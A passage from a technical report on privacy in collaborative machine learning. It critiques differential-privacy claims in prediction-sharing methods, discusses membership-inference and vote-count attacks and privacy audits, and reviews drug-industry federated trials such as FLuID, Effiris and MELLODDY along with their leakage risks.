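| | | 300 | 0.0452 | 0.0989 | 93.56% |
| | | 2,880 | 0.4342 | 0.6321 | 96.63% |
| Photographs | 300 | 16 | 0.0260 | 0.0583 | 74.40% |
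| | | 60 | 0.0867 | 0.1815 | 81.58% |
| | | 120 | 0.1734 | 0.3301 | 83.57% |
| | | 300 | 0.4336 | 0.6327 | 87.38% |

The stated values of $\varepsilon$ are too low. They match the formula only with base-10 logarithms, but differential privacy uses natural logarithms, which make the values 2.3 times larger. In the last row for each dataset, $\varepsilon$ should be 1.00.

The larger problem is $\delta$. It should be a negligible chance that the protection fails, such as the 0.00001 that Papernot and colleagues used, but here it is the chance that a patient's record goes into ordinary, unprotected training. About 10% of the records have no protection when a participant draws 300 of 2,880, and this rises to 63% when it draws 2,880 times. Accuracy in that last case was slightly higher than that of ordinary FedMD (96.15%), which is expected because the two methods are then almost the same.

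Drawing even a single record gives a $\delta$ of $1/n$, which is already too high to mean much, because a hospital that published one randomly chosen patient file in full would also satisfy it. For a sample of 300 letters, the guarantee allows an attack to find up to 11% of members at a 1% false positive rate. For 2,880 draws, it allows up to 66%, more than the 35.76% that the best attack by Shi and colleagues achieved against unprotected models.

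Sun and Lyu point out that their guarantee doesn't weaken with more questions or rounds, whereas the privacy loss from noisy votes keeps growing. This is true, but only because their guarantee doesn't cover the records drawn for training. Training on fewer records helps the patients whose records stay out. The others may be worse off, since a model with little training data tends to memorize more of it. Accuracy was good with only 16 letters in large part because the task had six classes and the models had already trained on labeled public digits.

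### Noise during training

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds noise at every training step. It first shortens any record's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, then adds noise in proportion to that limit:

$$\tilde g = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)$$

No record can contribute more than $C$ to a step, so its effect has a known limit even in a neural network. The privacy loss depends on the number of training steps, and the hospital can then answer any number of questions with the trained model without adding to that loss. In prediction sharing, however, participants use their private data again in every round, which increases the loss each time.

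Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD in DS-FL on CIFAR-10, with ten participants and little label skew (alpha = 10). They ran a membership inference attack in the second round, using the other participants as references.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | Label-mix divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 59.09% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
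| 0.3 | Over 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

The lowest noise level removed most of what the attack could find. It also left the label-mix attack no better than assuming equal shares of every class, which gives a divergence of about 0.05 at this level of skew.

The noise lowered accuracy substantially. In the main tests with the same skew, participants who trained alone and without noise reached 54.59%. Even the weakest noise left the models below that, so a hospital would have had a more accurate model by training alone. The comparison is rough, because DS-FL without noise reached 71.31% in the main tests and only 59.09% here, which suggests that the accuracies here come from early in training. Shi and colleagues also kept $C$ at 10 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show the best accuracy that noisy training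 can achieve.

### The gap between measured and guaranteed privacy

At the strongest noise level, the attack found 1.29% of members, hardly better than guessing. Yet an $\varepsilon$ of 231 guarantees practically nothing.

Both figures can be correct. The guarantee covers even the most exposed record, against an attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy training step. The server in the experiment saw only predictions, and the 1.29% is an average over many records. True leakage lies somewhere between the two figures, and the experiment can't show where. A hospital that accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 10,000 because it stopped this attack is relying on a test result, as it would with any defence that has no guarantee.

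Auditors try to narrow the gap by designing the strongest attack they can and calculating the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with its success. If that value is higher than the promised one, the proof or the code contains a mistake. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) did this for PATE, CaPC and two related methods in *Auditing Private Prediction*. The noise hides so much in a single label that they needed about 100 million trials per question. They couldn't retrain hundreds of teachers that often, so for PATE and CaPC they estimated how the teachers' votes vary and simulated the trials.

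Attackers who could repeat one chosen question learned the most. With ordinary questions, of the kind used to train a student model, PATE leaked a negligible amount, even when the attacker had planted a mislabeled record in the training data. CaPC leaked more than PATE with both kinds of question. PATE distributes its data among the teachers at random, which makes a given record's effect on the vote less predictable. In CaPC each hospital keeps its own data, so an added record can reliably flip that hospital's vote. Hospitals that share predictions also keep their own data, so PATE's lower leakage doesn't carry over to them.

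Chadha and colleagues also calculated the exact privacy loss for the votes in their tests. It was lower than the vote-based accounting had indicated, so part of the gap exists because the accounting overstates the loss, and better proofs could allow less noise for the same guarantee. The rest may come from weak attacks. They tried to design poisoned records that would change a PATE teacher's answers to many questions at once, but these worked no better than simple mislabeled records.

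A correct guarantee can also fail to cover something people expect it to. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) shows that PATE's hidden vote counts can be recovered by asking the same question many times. By the earlier formula, a 90–10 vote gives the losing label in about 27 of 1,000 answers and an 80–20 vote in about 62, so the frequencies reveal the split. Within the usual privacy budgets, the attack miscounted on average 11% of the votes for handwritten digits and 5% for house numbers.

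More noise made this attack more accurate. Without noise, every answer would be the same and reveal only the winning class. With noise, the other classes occasionally win, and how often each one wins depends on how many votes it received.

Vote counts can expose private information about the person a query is about. This doesn't break differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data. Wang and colleagues had 250 models predict whether people earned more than $50,000, after removing all information about education. The models disagreed more often about people with doctorates, a small minority in the data. An attacker could therefore guess "doctorate" whenever fewer than 75% of the models agreed. In a test group where half of the people had doctorates, 75% of those guesses were correct.

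The risk is small when the shared set contains only public images, and in CaPC the asking hospital already has its patient's record. Chadha et al. and Wang et al. both suggest storing each answer and returning the same one whenever a question is repeated. This works for a fixed shared set, but not in CaPC, where encryption hides the patient's scan from the answering hospitals, so they can't tell that they have answered the question before.

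## Trials with pharmaceutical companies' confidential data

Competing drug companies have tried both prediction sharing and parameter sharing on their confidential data. The data come from assays, laboratory tests that measure what a molecule does, such as whether it binds to a certain protein. A model trained on enough results can predict how a new molecule will behave before anyone makes it. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain that companies treat these results as trade secrets, since patents don't yet protect most of them. A competitor could copy an unpatented molecule if it learned the structure, and might work out a company's research programme just from the kinds of molecules the company tests.

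### FLuID and the hERG trial

Lhasa Limited, a software organisation in Leeds, tried a prediction-sharing method called FLuID ("federated learning using information distillation") with eight large drug companies. Hanser, Johnston and colleagues (2023) describe the trial in *From Private Data to Shared Knowledge* but don't name the companies. A paper on the method, *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. Sabnis and Delaunois (2025) of the drug company UCB announced it as joint research, so UCB was presumably one of the eight.

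The models predicted whether a molecule blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. Drugs that block it can disturb the heartbeat, and every company wants to avoid this, so hERG results are less sensitive than results on a new drug target. The trial had five steps:

1. Lhasa drew a million molecules at random from PubChem, a public database, and removed those that closely resembled others. This left 350,000.
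2. A separate model for each company learned from that company's own hERG results, which numbered between 3,000 and 70,000.
3. Each model predicted labels for the public molecules.
4. Lhasa merged the eight predictions for each molecule.
5. It kept the 22,000 most confident labels, half of them for blockers, and trained a student model on them.

In step 4, Lhasa gave more weight to companies that had tested similar molecules. If $L_i$ is company $i$'s prediction and $R_i$ its "reliability", a score for how close the molecule is to the company's training data, the merged label is

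$$L = \frac{\sum_i R_i L_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

Suppose three companies estimate the probability that a molecule blocks hERG as 0.80, 0.30 and 0.40, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Weighting by reliability gives a merged label of (0.72 + 0.03 + 0.08)/1.2 = 0.69, while a plain average would give 0.50, so the company with relevant experience can outweigh two that are guessing.

Lhasa tested the models on about 4,500 other public molecules and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Lhasa Limited's *Anticipating and mitigating adverse drug reactions through machine learning* (2023) reports that the student scored 0.546 and the companies' own models scored between 0.270 and 0.539, with an average of about 0.40. The student's lead over the best company's model was small enough to be chance. The student also beat the best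 model from an earlier study of public hERG data.

Adding companies beyond the fourth hardly improved the student model, and removing any one of the eight made little difference. A company weighing the risk of taking part might conclude that the others don't need its data.

Three companies also tested models on molecules newer than the training data. Models trained on the shared labels, public data and a company's own data did better than models trained on the company's data alone. Part of that gain may have come from the public data, which the companies could have used without sharing anything.

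Hanser and colleagues write that the method works "without a privacy leak", and Sabnis and Delaunois promise "complete privacy". Neither account mentions an attack or any other test of these claims.

### Roche's experience

Lhasa Limited turned the method into a commercial platform, Effiris, and invited seven companies to a further trial, which it says covered nine properties related to drug safety. Roche, one of the participants, published its own evaluation in *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* (Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger, 2023). Roche trained models for five of the properties on its older molecules and tested them on molecules it had first measured in 2020 or later.

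Models trained only on Roche's data performed best on two properties, including hERG. On two others, the best model was trained first on the shared labels and then on Roche's data. On the fifth, the top models performed almost equally well. Bassani and colleagues conclude that the shared models mostly did not outperform Roche's own, and they expect smaller companies to benefit more.

Bassani and colleagues' comparison was uneven. They scored Roche's models on every molecule but the Effiris models only on molecules for which the platform rated its predictions dependable, which favored Effiris. They could also tune the settings of Roche's models but not those of Effiris, which favored Roche. The clearer benefit was in coverage, because the shared labels let Effiris make dependable predictions for more new molecules.

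A later trial also found no gain over the best participant. According to an abstract by Guha and colleagues, apparently from 2026, eleven companies labeled about 133,000 public compounds with predictions of how widely each would spread through a rat's body. The student model's typical error on an external test was 0.51, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the companies' own models.

### MELLODDY

MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, used parameter sharing on a far larger scale. According to the abstract of *MELLODDY* (2022), ten companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 assays.

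Each company's network had two parts. A shared part, the "trunk", turned a description of the molecule into a set of internal values. A private part, the "head", turned those values into predictions for the company's own assays. With one hidden layer, company $k$'s network computes

$$h = \sigma(W_0 x), \qquad \hat y_k = W_k h$$

where $x$ is the molecule's "fingerprint", a list of the small chemical structures it contains, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. All companies share the weights $W_0$, while $W_k$ never leaves company $k$. In every training step, each company updated its head privately and sent its gradient for the trunk under secure aggregation.

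With this design, companies could learn from one another without saying what their assays measured. This isn't possible with FLuID, because participants have to agree on a property before labeling molecules for it.

All ten companies improved their models, with markedly larger gains in predicting safety and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug). Most gains were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a secondary account, reports gains of 4% for classification and 2% for numerical predictions on a measure called "relative improvement of proximity to perfection". The name suggests that this is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the companies closed. If so, a 4% gain would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71. Coverage, the share of molecules that the models could classify with confidence, again improved more than accuracy,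 rising by a median of 12%.

The gains were also uneven. A former AstraZeneca scientist interviewed for *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) said that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed little gained more.

### MELLODDY's privacy checks

The published accounts of MELLODDY, unlike those of FLuID, include attack results. Oldenhof and colleagues report that a membership inference attack on a single company's update was more than 90% accurate. In *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) gave this risk the highest severity rating, because a successful attack could disclose a company's business strategy.

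The fingerprints add a further risk because the gradient for a structure's weights is exactly zero when no molecule in the batch contains that structure. Someone who saw one company's gradient could therefore list many of the structures in its batch, much as they could tell which words a user typed from the gradient of a simple text model.

Secure aggregation hides the individual gradients. A participant can still attack their sum and learn that some company trained on a certain molecule, but not which company. This protection fails if a single company joins or leaves, because a change in the results then points to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that allow companies to join or leave only in groups. They rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much, and judged the remaining risks acceptable.

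World Pharma Today cites a project spokesperson as saying that the platform also passed extensive security audits by an outside company and by each partner's IT team. Such audits can show that the software works as designed, but not how much the sum of the gradients reveals.

### The two approaches side by side

| | FLuID and Effiris | MELLODDY |
|---|---|---|
| Each company sends | Predictions and reliability scores for over 300,000 public molecules | Gradients of the shared layers, in every training step |
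| The coordinator sees | Each company's values | Only the sum |
| Other companies see | Merged labels | Updated shared layers |
| A leak could reveal | What kinds of molecules a particular company has tested | That one of the ten companies trained on a certain molecule |
| Property predicted | Known to all participants | Private |
| Model design | Can differ, though Lhasa's trials used its own designs | Identical shared layers |
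| Engineering | Lhasa's software at each company, and one exchange of labels per model | Linked cloud systems, common data preparation, and training in step |

FLuID is the simpler system, and a single exchange exposes much less information to an attacker than thousands of updates do. But participants have to trust Lhasa, which merges the companies' predictions and checks their quality. Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy preserving federated learning* (2023) calls Lhasa an "honest broker".

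Secure aggregation could reduce the need for that trust. The merged label requires only two sums, one of $R_iL_i$ and one of $R_i$, so Lhasa could calculate it without seeing any company's values. Lhasa's published descriptions don't include secure aggregation, and some quality checks may require seeing the predictions separately.

### How the choice of public molecules matters

Bassani and colleagues found that the public molecules overlapped little with Roche's. They recommend choosing more drug-like public molecules, which the companies would label more accurately and which would be more relevant to the molecules they develop. Random molecules are also rarely active. For one brain receptor, Lhasa wanted 10,000 positive labels, but one type of model produced only 5,085 that qualified.

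More drug-like molecules would probably also expose more, mainly because of the reliability scores. In the example above, Lhasa can infer from a score of 0.9 that the first company has tested something very similar. Lhasa can use scores for 300,000 molecules to work out roughly which areas of chemistry a company has been working in. If two companies' scores for the same molecule are both high, Lhasa also learns that their research overlaps. MELLODDY's researchers treated such overlap as confidential, and *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* rules out computing which of one partner's molecules resemble another's.

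Bassani and colleagues acknowledge a small risk from these scores. They argue that Lhasa never sees the companies' models, that the merged labels can't be traced back, and that any leak would concern only public molecules. The last argument is weak because a company's interest in a public molecule can be secret, and because predictions on public examples can reveal information about private ones, as Jagielski and colleagues showed with the photograph of the parrot.

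Nobody appears to have published an attack on FLuID's labels. The nearest evidence comes from Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024), who attacked models of four molecular properties in *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*. Their attacker saw only a model's logits for the suspected molecules. One model was trained on 859 molecules to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The likelihood ratio attack identified 23 of them with no false positives, whereas guessing would have found about two. Adding a second attack raised the number to 53.

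Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer class. The same pattern appeared in the other datasets with uneven classes, and Krüger and colleagues point out that rare molecules are often the most valuable. Larger training sets gave more protection. On hERG, with 137,853 training molecules, only one of the two attacks beat guessing at this strict setting. The companies in the FLuID trial had between 3,000 and 70,000 hERG results each, so their exposure may lie in between. Networks that process a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds leaked the least.

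These attacks need the model's prediction for the suspected molecule, so they would work on FLuID only for molecules in the public set. Lhasa selected that set at random, keeping 350,000 of PubChem's roughly 100 million molecules, so a given PubChem molecule had about a 0.35% chance of being included.

A set of well-studied molecules can overlap heavily with companies' training data. In *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues (2025) collected 10,264 molecules from the literature on a common test for DNA damage. Four companies then removed every molecule that matched or nearly matched one in their own training data, which left 2,442. Companies using FLuID could remove matches in the same way, but whoever collects the lists of removed molecules learns what each company has tested.

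### Industrial use in 2026

Most current industry networks share model updates. Amsen describes three. Through TuneLab, Eli Lilly gives other companies access to its models in return for training on their data. In the FAITE pilot, five companies train models for antibodies and similar drugs. Members of the AI Structural Biology Network train OpenFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. Apheris, which provides software for such networks, states in *Federated Learning* that OpenFold3 improved after training across five companies. In *ADMET Network*, it reports another collaboration with more than 960,000 private measurements from 710 assays. Both are company statements, and neither gives the result of a privacy attack.

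One likely reason for this preference is that members often want to improve one particular model, so they gain nothing from being able to use different designs. Another is that OpenFold3 predicts three-dimensional atom positions, which are harder to merge than yes-or-no labels.

In Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues' project, BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi exchanged even simpler parameters. They published the coefficients of small linear models, partly to avoid the complex infrastructure that they associate with MELLODDY and Effiris. The combined models were slightly better than the best single one. Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues say the shared file contains "no trace of the training series", but it includes the average of every input. For a fingerprint input, this average is the share of training molecules that have a certain structure. In a set of 1,000 molecules, an average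 of 0.001 would reveal that exactly one has it.

Prediction sharing has been used beyond benchmark data mainly for drug safety and related properties, where Effiris and the eleven-company trial used confidential results. No comparable use with hospitals' confidential patient data appears to have been published, and the medical studies of prediction sharing have relied on image benchmarks.

Neither approach helps where the industry as a whole has run too few experiments. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) names tests in living animals and clinical results as the main gaps. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and make it public. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this for data on how small molecules bind to proteins.
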